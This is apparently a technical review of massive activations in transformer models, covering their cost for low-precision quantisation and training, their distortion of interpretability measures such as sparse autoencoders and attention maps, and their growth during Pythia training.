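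*TWEO* provides a measured counterpart to this example. Its penalty on large activations is the average of $(a/3)^4$ over every entry $a$ in the outputs of all layers. Before averaging, an entry of 0.2 contributes 0.00002 and an entry of 30 contributes 10,000. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with and without this penalty, then rounded their activations to 8 bits, including those in the residual stream. These are the perplexities:

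| Model | Training | 16-bit | 8-bit, one scale for all tokens | 8-bit, one scale per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | ordinary | 20.04 | 82.94 | 21.19 |
| | TWEO | 18.83 | 20.21 | 19.00 |
| 350 million | ordinary | 16.77 | 1,451 | 19.76 |
| | TWEO | 15.18 | 16.28 | 15.34 |
| 1.5 billion | ordinary | 13.84 | 1,799 | 22.42 |
| | TWEO | 12.39 | 12.86 | 12.43 |

A separate scale per token prevents the collapse, but perplexity still rises by 62% in the largest ordinary model, mostly because of rounding in the residual stream. SmoothQuant divides large activation channels by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor. Combined with per-token scales, it gave a perplexity of 14.01 with the residual stream left in 16 bits, 1.2% above the original, and 21.93 with the residual stream in 8 bits.

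The size of a model's largest activation is a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model loses in low-precision arithmetic. The same experiments tested two image models in 8-bit arithmetic with one activation scale per tensor. Swin-S, whose largest final activation was 1,758, lost 2.5 points of accuracy, while Swin-B, whose largest was 876, lost 43 points.

### Training in FP8

FP8 is a floating-point format, so its values are closer together near zero than those of 8-bit integers. Its more precise version has a maximum of 448, which all four of LLaMA2-7B's massive activations exceed. Scaling the largest of them, 2,622, down to 448 turns an entry of 0.2 into 0.034, which FP8 still represents reasonably well. If the largest activation were 30,000, the same entry would become 0.003, close to the format's smallest positive value (about 0.002), and the rounding error would be around 30%.

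Ordinary GPT-2 models reached activations of that size in the *TWEO* experiments, and all of them failed in FP8. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 93.28 in FP8, compared with 13.84 in bfloat16. With the penalty, its perplexity was 12.58 in FP8 and 12.39 in bfloat16. (The paper's text and table disagree on some results. For example, the text gives 193.2 instead of 93.28.) FP8 training with the penalty ran 36% faster than bfloat16 training.

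The test was deliberately harsh, using FP8 even for normalisation and the output layer, with one scale per tensor based on the previous 16 steps. A spike that grew suddenly could therefore overflow before the scale adjusted. A small GPT-2 with attention biases also did badly in FP8, with a perplexity of 24.93 compared with 19.79 in bfloat16, although its activations never exceeded 163.

DeepSeek-V3 shows that massive activations don't rule out FP8 training. Its developers trained it largely in FP8, using separate scales for small groups of values and higher precision for sensitive parts, and the survey by Qiu and colleagues found massive activations in the finished model. *TWEO* fairly objects that this approach is complicated and gives up some of FP8's speed, but those drawbacks don't make it infeasible.

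### Training in four bits

A four-bit floating-point number has eight possible magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVFP4, a format for NVIDIA's recent chips, stores values in blocks of 16, each with its own scale. If the hidden state of LLaMA2-7B's first token were stored this way, the block containing the spike of 2,622 would have a scale of 437, and its other 15 entries would become zero. Only two of the hidden state's 256 blocks contain spikes, so the the other 254 would not be affected.

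In the forward pass, each block holds 16 neighbouring dimensions of one token. A residual sink can therefore cause the other values in its block to be rounded to zero at nearly every token, while a massive activation does this at only one or two. When training computes the gradients of the weights, each block instead holds the values of one dimension at 16 tokens. A massive activation can then cause the values at the other 15 tokens to be rounded to zero, while a residual sink shares its block with values of similar size.

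NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its developers randomly rotated the inputs of the weight-gradient multiplication to spread each outlier over its block. Rotating the inputs of the other two multiplications brought no measurable benefit in smaller tests. The loss was less than 1% higher than with FP8 training for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, was 62.58%, compared with 62.62% for FP8, but the average coding score was 56.67%, compared with 59.52%.

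The recipe kept about 16% of the linear layers in bfloat16, because training diverged when all of them used four bits. With a better recipe, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, reduced the final loss gap with bfloat16 to below 1.2% in an eight-billion-parameter model, but the model still diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used four bits. They suspect a failure of representation that reducing rounding errors can't fix, but they don't trace it to massive activations.

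NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest run, which showed both kinds of instability. The 550-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4. On average, its loss was less than 0.4% higher than that of continuations trained in bfloat16. Training diverged twice. The first time, the developers had started summing the output layer's gradients in lower precision, and returning to 32-bit sums solved the problem. The second time, switching everything to bfloat16 didn't help, but lowering the learning rate earlier did. Well before this second divergence, the overall size of the hidden states in early layers had begun to spike sharply. The developers could not identify the cause, and they don't say whether a few entries produced the spikes.

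### Which outliers cause trouble in four bits

Other work on four-bit training points mainly to outliers that occupy whole channels. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, examined the largest 0.1% of activations in a small Qwen3 model. In deep layers late in training, a dimension's average over all tokens typically accounted for about 95% of the squared size of an outlier in that dimension. The average can't account for a massive activation in this way, because an entry of 2,622 at one of 4,096 tokens adds only 0.64 to it. The outliers in the study are therefore much closer to residual sinks than to massive activations.

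Subtracting the average before rounding reduced the gap in loss relative to bfloat16 from 2.70% to 1.19%, while NVIDIA's rotation reduced it only to 2.05%. Both methods had small effects in a seven-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, where the gap was 1.03% with neither method, 0.81% with subtraction and 1.10% with rotation.

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, also found channels with persistently large values, and local outliers remained even in a model with linear attention. They reduced that model's loss gap from 0.94% to 0.58% by compensating for rounding errors in those channels and keeping sensitive operations in higher precision. Removing softmax sinks, and the massive activations that go with them, would therefore not solve every problem of four-bit training.

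Qiu and colleagues tested four-bit arithmetic on finished 24-billion-parameter models. Their changes in FP8 were minor, so they concentrated on four-bit weights and activations. These are average scores on eleven benchmarks:

| Design | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

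With SmoothQuant, four-bit quantization lowered scores by 1.23 points for GatedNorm, about 1.5 for gated attention alone and 2.76 for PreAffine. Without SmoothQuant, the drops were 1.36, 1.82 and 3.15 points. GatedNorm helped most on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, where its score fell by 2.9 points without SmoothQuant, compared with 7.4 for gated attention alone.

The comparison concerns residual sinks, because all three models use gated attention, which had already suppressed massive activations. It is also another reason not to judge a model by its largest activation. PreAffine cut the peak in the residual stream from 1,960 to 988, yet the model degraded more under four-bit arithmetic. PreAffine only moves the outlier into the normalisation step.

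### How much the cost counts

Developers can keep a model's massive activations and still use low precision in several ways. The simplest is mixed precision, which leaves the residual stream or a few sensitive layers in 16 bits. A more general method is rotation, which spreads large activations across many dimensions. Spreading LLaMA2-7B's two largest evenly over 4,096 dimensions would reduce the first token's maximum from 2,622 to about 65, and the 8-bit step from 20.6 to 0.5. If all tokens shared one scale, an entry of 0.2 would still round to zero, so rotation works best with a separate scale for each token.

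A third method puts a fixed prefix before the text so that the spikes occur in the prefix. Since the prefix can't attend to later tokens, a developer can compute its keys and values once in high precision and store them. Owen and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, and another that leaves the spike-producing modules unquantised. For LLaMA2-7B, the prefix would need a full stop or line break as well as a first token, because spikes occur at both.

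These methods add overhead. In measurements by Cao and colleagues, rotation made four-bit training steps about 7% slower, and subtracting averages made them about 2% slower. Mixed precision requires repeated conversion between formats. But the loss in quality can be small. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares bfloat16 and NVFP4 versions of one model on 13 benchmarks and finds an average difference of 0.15 points in favour of bfloat16. Individual results range from a loss of 2.39 points to a gain of 1.89. The size of that model's activations is unclear, so this is evidence about four-bit arithmetic in general.

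The difficulty of handling massive activations in low precision is therefore a good reason to avoid them when another design trains equally well, especially for chips that support only float16 or software that uses one fixed scale, but a weak reason to accept a worse model. In the GPT-2 experiments, SmoothQuant with a 16-bit residual stream raised the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity by 1.2%. Simple rounding of weights and activations, including the residual stream, raised the TWEO model's perplexity by 1.9%, so its advantage at 8 bits was mainly that it could use a simpler quantisation method. At four bits, a fair test would compare two models with equally strong residual sinks, only one of which had massive activations, each quantised with the method that suited it best.

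## What they do to the study of hidden states

Researchers usually study what a model represents by comparing its hidden states, averaging them, measuring their spread, or training small models to extract information from them. Most of these methods square entries or multiply them together, so a few entries thousands of times larger than the rest can determine the result.

### Similarity, norms and averages

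In the LLaMA2-7B example, the first token's spikes of 2,622 and 1,547 form a vector of length 3,044 (its norm). Suppose the token's other entries have a root mean square of 0.5, which is above the median of 0.2 because some entries are much larger than the median. Together they have a norm of 32. Now take the first tokens of two texts, with the same spikes and unrelated remainders. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is

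$$\frac{3044^2}{3044^2+32^2} \approx 0.9999$$

Without the spikes, it would be about 0. The spikes also distort norms. In a text of 1,024 tokens, if the first token has a norm of about 3,000 and the other tokens each have a norm of 32, the first token accounts for about 90% of the total squared norm.

The spikes also distort averages, though less visibly. Researchers often average a sentence's hidden states to represent it as one vector. The spikes contribute 152 to the average of a 20-token sentence and 76 to that of a 40-token sentence, while the ordinary tokens, if unrelated, contribute only about 7 and 5. The distance between the two averages would therefore mostly reflect the difference in sentence length. Subtracting the mean hidden state can also make unrelated tokens look similar. In a 128-token text, the spikes shift the mean by about 24, so subtracting it moves every ordinary token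 by about 24 in the same direction and gives two unrelated tokens a similarity of 0.36.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found this problem in real models three years before the term "massive activation" appeared. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In a late layer of BERT, removing a single dimension changed the similarities so much that the new values explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones.

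The "rogue dimensions" include both massive activations and residual sinks. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere, as expected from massive activations. In the last layer of XLNet, the dominant dimension averaged 180 across all tokens, which makes it a residual sink.

When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed the dominant dimensions in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predictions hardly changed. LLaMA2's performance collapsed when Mingjie Sun's group zeroed its massive activations. The two results are compatible because Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed entries after normalisation, so the other entries kept their size, and at a point where no later attention block needed a sink.

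They recommend standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer. It also removed an apparent loss of quality in the last layers, which earlier studies had taken for a real change in what the model represents. In the 1,024-token example, standardisation would lower the similarity of the two first tokens from 0.9999 to about 0.33. Standardisation works because Adam tends to concentrate large values in single coordinates. If a model spread the same magnitude over all its coordinates, cosine similarity would be just as distorted, but standardisation would have no outlying dimension to correct.

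### Compression valleys

The hidden states of a text form a matrix with one row per token. Its squared singular values $\sigma_j^2$ divide the total squared size among perpendicular directions, with as much as possible in the first. If $p_j$ is the share of direction $j$, the entropy of the matrix is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

which is low when a few directions hold nearly everything. In many language models it drops steeply in the middle layers and later recovers. Researchers call the drop a "compression valley", and some have taken it as a sign that the model discards detail halfway through.

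Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, argue that massive activations cause the drop. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token, $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared norms, and $\alpha$ the share of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. That direction then holds $M + \alpha R$ of the total, and the top direction must hold at least as much:

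$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The top direction's share is therefore at least $p = (M+\alpha R)/(M+R)$. Entropy is highest when the rest is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, which gives

$$H \le -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

In the 1,024-token example, suppose all tokens are perpendicular to one another. The 1,023 ordinary tokens alone would have an entropy of 10 bits, almost the highest possible. Adding the first token lowers it to 1.5 bits, although the other tokens are as varied as before.

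In six models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy fell at the same layers where the first token's norm jumped. The layer-to-layer changes in the two had an average correlation of −0.9. In LLaMA3-8B, they kept massive activations from forming by deleting the first feed-forward block's output at the start marker. Entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink at that token went from 85–100% to zero. (The paper gives these entropies in bits, but a caption describes the measure as normalised, so they are probably fractions of the maximum.) Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build their massive activations in several stages, and the drop in entropy disappeared only when the researchers removed every stage. They also mention models in which sinks remained after the drop had disappeared.

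Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed sinks at the first token of GPT-OSS-20B, mainly in the middle layers, and suggest that the model still relies on massive activations there. This conflicts with the survey by Qiu and colleagues, which found neither massive activations nor sinks on real tokens in the GPT-OSS family. The two groups used different measures. The norm of a whole token can be large without any single massive entry, and the survey's averages over layers could hide a spike in only a few layers.

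### One token or the whole representation?

The ablation shows that massive activations cause the valley, but it can't show whether the other tokens lose any variety, because removing the sinks also changes what every later token receives. A more direct test leaves the model alone and drops the spike token from the measurement. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with a closely related measure, the share of variance along the first principal component (the direction in which hidden states vary most). These are results for middle layers, on texts of up to 128 tokens:

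| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Without first and special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, and in Llama-3.1-8B with its start marker, the dominant direction comes almost entirely from one token per text. Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B don't fit this pattern, most likely because they have additional spike tokens. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that certain models have a second class of sinks besides the start marker, so dropping position zero isn't a reliable remedy. Dropping tokens with extreme norms works better. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens with extreme norms (roughly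 one per 128-token text) in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the top direction's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%.

The share also depends on the length of the chunks researchers split the text into. For one layer of Pythia-160M, it was 88% with 128-token chunks, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. Spike tokens make up a smaller fraction of longer chunks, so two studies of the same layer could report very different amounts of compression.

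So for most of these models, the valley mainly describes a few tokens. This weakens a further claim by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. They found that linear classifiers and text-embedding tasks perform best with hidden states from 25–75% of the way through the model. They attribute this to compression, which they think concentrates useful information in fewer dimensions. But a huge norm at the first token doesn't make the other tokens' hidden states any simpler. Middle layers may work best because their hidden states already contain context from other tokens but aren't yet specialised for predicting the next one. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same theory to reach the opposite practical conclusion. It takes features from layer 10 of Evo, a model trained on DNA, because massive activations and compression begin at layer 11.

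Shi and colleagues similarly say that massive activations reduce the diversity of the hidden states that attention receives. Their measurements show this for the first token but not for the rest of the text.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction, called a feature, corresponds to something meaningful, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Massive activations distort the usual measure of an SAE's quality, which is how much variance it reconstructs. They also distort the measure researchers use to rank its features, which is how much worse the model predicts when they switch one off.

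If a share $w$ of the variance lies along the first principal component, and the SAE reconstructs that component almost perfectly, then

$$\text{total error} \approx (1-w) \times \text{error on everything else}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the top direction's share of the variance, $w$, is about 99.9%. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the top direction, which distinguishes ordinary tokens.

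To test the rankings, they trained the same SAE several times from different random starting points. In the five worst-affected models, 44 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Many combinations of features can add up to the same spike, and each run learns a different one. On spike tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features help reconstruct the spike. These features also have components in other directions, which cancel one another out. Switching off one feature disrupts this cancellation, which damages the model's predictions and makes the feature look important.

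Studies treat spike tokens differently. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) standardises every dimension before training, while *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses raw hidden states from all 128 positions of each text. Raw inputs may have done little harm in the second paper, because it studies the 70-million-parameter Pythia, and Delisle and Tan didn't find unreliable rankings in a close variant of that model. Delisle and Tan report that, among publicly released SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out start and end markers, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every token to the same size, and Qwen Scope leaves out tokens with extreme norms, using an unspecified cutoff.

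Leaving tokens out is a drawback when the SAE's output replaces the real hidden states, as in experiments that switch features off. Delisle and Tan compared leaving tokens out with a method they call "bypass", which removes the top direction before training and adds it back to the SAE's output. The table gives each model's perplexity when the SAE's output replaces its hidden states, calculated from their reported losses.

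| Model | SAE trained on all tokens | Top direction bypassed | SAE trained without high-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 204.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24.4 | 24.1 | 33.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.2 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.9 | 20.8 | 43.3 |

A filtered SAE, trained without spike tokens, reconstructs those tokens badly, and the error spreads through attention. On ordinary tokens, the filtered SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B were slightly better than the standard ones, but the one for Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly worse (34% error outside the top direction, against 28% for the standard one). Filtering is therefore reasonable for describing ordinary tokens but risky for experiments that run the model on reconstructed states.

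Bypass avoids this trade-off. Across the models with unreliable rankings, it raised the share of top-50 features with a match in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, leaving features aligned with the top direction out of the ranking is enough. In a test of whether chosen features could switch a verb between "is" and "are" when the subject changed, excluding those features raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

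### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from a hidden state. A spike token's hidden state gives it almost no useful information, and including one in an average adds a term that depends on text length. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which uses Qwen2.5 models to detect answers that a source text doesn't support, avoids most of the problem by averaging only over the answer's tokens. It does this because the source and question are the same whether or not the answer is faithful, not because of massive activations. It also standardises each dimension, because the penalty that keeps a probe's weights small would otherwise barely restrain the weights on high-variance dimensions.

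Researchers lose little by discarding norms. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that probes trained on hidden states rescaled to length 1 perform about as well as probes trained on raw states, while probes trained on norms alone perform close to chance. It also notes that pooling early sink positions with later tokens greatly inflates the measured variation in norms. In the 128-token version of the running example, one token alone would make the standard deviation of the norms almost five times their mean.

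A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. The usual method averages the differences in hidden states between pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. According to *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), most studies read only the last token of each prompt, then add the vector at all input positions. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also reads the last token, but adds the vector at every position during generation.

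Reading the hidden state at the last token usually avoids spikes, but not always. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break carries spikes with a combined norm of about 933. If only one prompt in one of a hundred pairs ends on such a token, that pair alone adds a vector of norm about 9 to the average difference. Unrelated differences between ordinary tokens would average out to a norm of about half that.

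Adding a steering vector at a spike token does very little, except before the layer that writes the spike. In the example, a vector of norm 16 is half as long as an ordinary token's hidden state, but only 0.5% as long as the first token's. Before that layer, the first token's hidden state is still ordinary, so steering could turn it away from the direction that triggers the massive activation and change the attention sink that later layers use.

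### Attention maps and registers

Attention maps show how much each token attends to every other, and people often use them to judge which words are relevant to the model's output. Heavy attention to a spike token doesn't indicate relevance, because the token passes on nearly the same value vector whatever the text is about. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe such attention as an approximate "no-op", because the value vector is also close to zero. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink with a value vector of length 0.1 and 10% to a noun with one of length 2, the noun contributes more than twice as much to the output (0.20 against 0.09). Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector therefore measures a token's contribution better than the weight alone.

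Deleting the sink from the attention map and rescaling the rest creates a different error. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to the sink and 4% to one noun. After rescaling, the noun has 80%, so a head that was almost switched off looks strongly focused. The sink's share of attention is also informative. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that it varies between prompts in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, so it can show which texts a head responds to.

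Image transformers are the clearest case. Their tokens are patches of the image. In some models, massive activations appear at a few patches, often in the background, and these patches show up as bright spots in the attention maps. Darcet and colleagues proposed adding blank "register" tokens, which made the maps smooth. They suggested that models used the bright patches, and later the registers, to gather information about the whole image.

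The earlier result from Mingjie Sun and colleagues counts against that explanation. When they fixed every register to its average, ImageNet accuracy in the largest model stayed at 87.0%. In that model, the token that summarises the image for classification directs most of its last-layer attention to one of the registers. A token can therefore receive most of the attention without carrying any information about the image that classification needs. The test covers only classification, so registers might still hold information needed for other tasks, such as outlining objects.

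Registers also reduce the distortion in the other measurements. In the DINOv2-base image model, Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 96% of the variance in patches, compared with 4% in the version trained with registers. They got the same 4% without retraining by redirecting the output of 50 neurons into an extra token.

Masking the affected patches is less effective. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that masking the massive tokens in an image model causes other patches to become massive in their place, in a roughly fixed order. It also reports that concentrating attention on a few tokens is critical for producing good features, although in later layers it slightly hinders gathering information for classification.

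### Nuisance or component?

Researchers can treat massive activations as a nuisance to mask, or as a rare example of an internal component they understand well. There is a strong case for masking them when the aim is to describe what a model represents about a text, because the spikes carry almost no information about the words and can dominate any measure based on squared size.

The mechanism behind massive activations is well understood. Researchers can trace one from particular weights, through a single direction in the residual stream, to the keys and values of an attention sink. Few features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been traced so completely. Their purpose is less well understood, because removing them severely damages some models and barely affects others, and there are still competing explanations for why training produces them.

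Anyone who leaves massive activations out of the analysis entirely loses the explanation for why many heads contribute so little, and may misread the effects of an experiment that disturbs an attention sink. It is better to exclude them from the statistics, report their size and position separately, and leave them in place whenever the model runs.

Knowing where massive activations are also lets researchers test whether they explain an odd result. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) replaces attention with an average and tracks the resulting error. In Llama-3.2-3B, the error suddenly grew in an early feed-forward block, mostly in the dimensions that hold massive activations. Excluding the start marker and similar tokens didn't remove the effect, and neither did holding those dimensions fixed. The study traced it to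 a few of the block's intermediate entries, which small errors on common function words had pushed across the bend in SiLU.

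## How they grow during training and what that says about optimisation

Researchers can work out from a finished model which weights produce a massive activation, but they need snapshots from throughout training to learn when it appeared or what stopped it growing. Few developers publish these, and most of the evidence comes from the Pythia family. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides 154 snapshots of each model, from the random starting weights to the final step, 143,000.

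### Two patterns in nine models

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues followed nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with 188 layers in total. At 37 or more points in training, they ran ten text sequences through each model and divided the largest activation in each layer's output by the median. This ratio varies so little between texts that ten sequences give an average standard error of about 2%.

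The untrained models have no massive activations, so training creates them. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, the ratio rises quickly, peaks within about 60,000 steps and then falls. In the middle layers it climbs roughly logarithmically, reaches much higher values and is still rising when training ends. The contrast is sharpest in models with at least 410 million parameters, although the 2.8-billion-parameter model is noisy.

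The ratio of the largest activation to the median can rise without the largest activation growing, because the median may be falling, as it did in the 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained. Studies that measure the largest activation itself have found different effects of longer training. In the Ling-mini models, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the largest activation was 1.34 times as large after longer training, but cautions that this isn't causal evidence. In the seven-billion-parameter model of Shangwen Sun and colleagues, doubling the amount of training text halved the largest activation.

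The timing of their growth is only weak evidence of what massive activations do. In Pythia-1.4B, Fahradyan and colleagues found that the largest activations grew at about the same time as the model became more robust to small changes in its token embeddings. Language models improve in many other ways during the same period, so this timing is consistent with almost any explanation of what the activations do.

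### A curve with five parameters

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues describe both patterns with one formula for the ratio at training step $t$:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\log(x_t) + K, \qquad x_t = \gamma t + t_0$$

The logarithm makes the curve rise and the exponential eventually pulls it down. $A$ sets the height of the rise and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. $\gamma$ converts training steps into the curve's own time scale, $t_0$ shifts the starting point, and $K$ is the level the ratio would approach if training went on forever. Setting the slope to zero gives the time of the peak:

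$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{e^{W(1/\lambda)} - t_0}{\gamma}$$

Here $W$ is the Lambert function, which undoes the operation of multiplying a number by its own exponential.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, $t_0 = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$, the peak comes at about step 47,000. If $\gamma$ is a fifth as large, the peak comes at about step 236,000, long after Pythia's training ends, so only the rise appears during training.

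Averaged over all 188 layers, the fit has an $R^2$ of 0.984, where 1 would be perfect. (The paper's tables disagree about whether the fit is worst for the model with 14 million parameters or the one with 160 million.) The formula describes the data well, but this doesn't show that it can forecast, because the researchers fitted each curve to the layer's whole training history. A formula with five adjustable numbers can also match many smooth curves. A simpler formula, borrowed from the study of oscillating systems, did almost as well in some models, with an $R^2$ of 0.962 against 0.963 in Pythia-1.4B, but much worse in Pythia-160M, at 0.63 against 0.93. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues say they have no theoretical reason for their formula.

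The paper claims more about the peak than its fit supports. It reports that $\lambda$ always takes a value that allows a peak, but the fitting procedure forced $\lambda$ to be positive, and the formula has a peak for every positive $\lambda$. For a layer whose massive activations were still rising at step 143,000, the later peak is therefore an assumption.

The same goes for $K$, which they call the steady-state value. In the slower of the two examples above, the ratio at the end of training is $K + 0.92A$ and still going up, yet the formula has it eventually falling all the way back to $K$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, as it can be for a steadily rising layer, the difficulty gets worse:

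$$A\log(\gamma t + t_0) + K = A\log\!\left(t + \frac{t_0}{\gamma}\right) + \big(A\log\gamma + K\big)$$

The data then determine only the sum in the last bracket. A larger $\gamma$ with a smaller $K$ gives the same curve if $t_0$ grows in proportion to $\gamma$, so the time scale and final level mean little for these layers.

### Predicting the curve from the architecture

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues then tried to predict the five parameters from each layer's position and the model's dimensions. They tested several standard regression methods on a held-out fifth of the data. These are the best scores, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

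| Parameter | What it controls | Best $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | final level | 0.847 |
| $\lambda$ | strength of the decay | 0.664 |
| $A$ | height | 0.476 |
| $t_0$ | time offset | 0.447 |
| $\gamma$ | timing of the peak | 0.056 |

(For $K$, the paper's text gives 0.8186.) The paper suggests that designers could use $\gamma$ to make peaks occur earlier, but $\gamma$ is the one parameter that the architecture hardly predicts.

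The score for $K$ is also less impressive than it looks, because the 188 data points are layers of only nine models, and neighbouring layers behave alike. If the held-out fifth was a random sample of layers, most of those layers had close neighbours in the regression's training data. Predicting every layer of a model left out of that data would be a much harder test, and a more relevant one for somebody designing a new model.

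Nor can nine Pythia models separate the effects of different design choices. Biderman and colleagues list these dimensions for the eight largest, and the head size follows from them:

| Model | Layers | Width | Heads | Head size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 0.001 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 0.0006 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 0.0003 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 0.0003 |
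| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 0.0002 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 0.00016 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 0.00012 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 0.00012 |

The larger models are mostly deeper and wider, and they train at lower learning rates, so the effect of one of these differences can show up in a regression as the effect of another.

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues conclude that model design governs massive activations, so designers can anticipate them before training. But all the Pythia models share one weight decay coefficient and one optimiser, so the study could not have detected the effects of those settings. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues changed only the training settings of a seven-billion-parameter model, keeping its architecture fixed, the largest activation ranged from 1,447 to 12,275. One of those settings was Adam's $\beta_2$, which controls how far back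 the running average of squared gradients reaches. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.999 cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,855 but worsened perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7.

The experiments don't test the study's broader claim that its findings have significant implications for stability, interpretability and optimisation. The researchers didn't remove any activations, change any training runs, or measure loss spikes or divergence. Their evidence is a careful record of when the ratio rises and falls in one family of models.

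### Head size and head count

In the regression, the best predictor of $K$ is the number of attention heads divided by the width of the hidden state. Fewer heads per dimension go with a higher $K$, and according to the paper, designers could raise $K$ by removing heads or widening the model. In Pythia, however, the width always equals the number of heads times the head size, so this predictor is one divided by the head size. The eight models in the table have only four different head sizes, and only one model has a head size of 256.

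Shangwen Sun and colleagues varied head size and head count separately:

| Heads | Head size | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 256 | 16 | 10.4 | 30.8% | 1,750 |
| 128 | 32 | 10.3 | 41.1% | 1,916 |
| 64 | 64 | 10.2 | 44.1% | 2,523 |
| 32 | 128 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 16 | 256 | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |
| 16 | 128 | 10.3 | 41.7% | 1,936 |
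| 8 | 128 | 10.4 | 37.1% | 1,253 |

In the top six rows, the number of heads times the head size is always 4,096, as in Pythia. As the heads become fewer and larger, the spikes grow until the head size reaches 128, which agrees with the regression, and then shrink slightly. The last two rows keep the head size at 128 and remove heads. The regression predicts larger spikes in this case, but going from 32 heads to 8 cuts the largest activation by two thirds.

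So the Pythia result is probably about head size, and the advice about removing heads is wrong, at least for this model. Shangwen Sun and colleagues suggest that a larger head has more room to keep the sink token's key apart from the other keys. (The comparison isn't exact. They measured the largest activation at the end of training, whereas $K$ is an extrapolated ratio, and the models with 8 and 16 heads of size 128 also have less attention capacity in total.)

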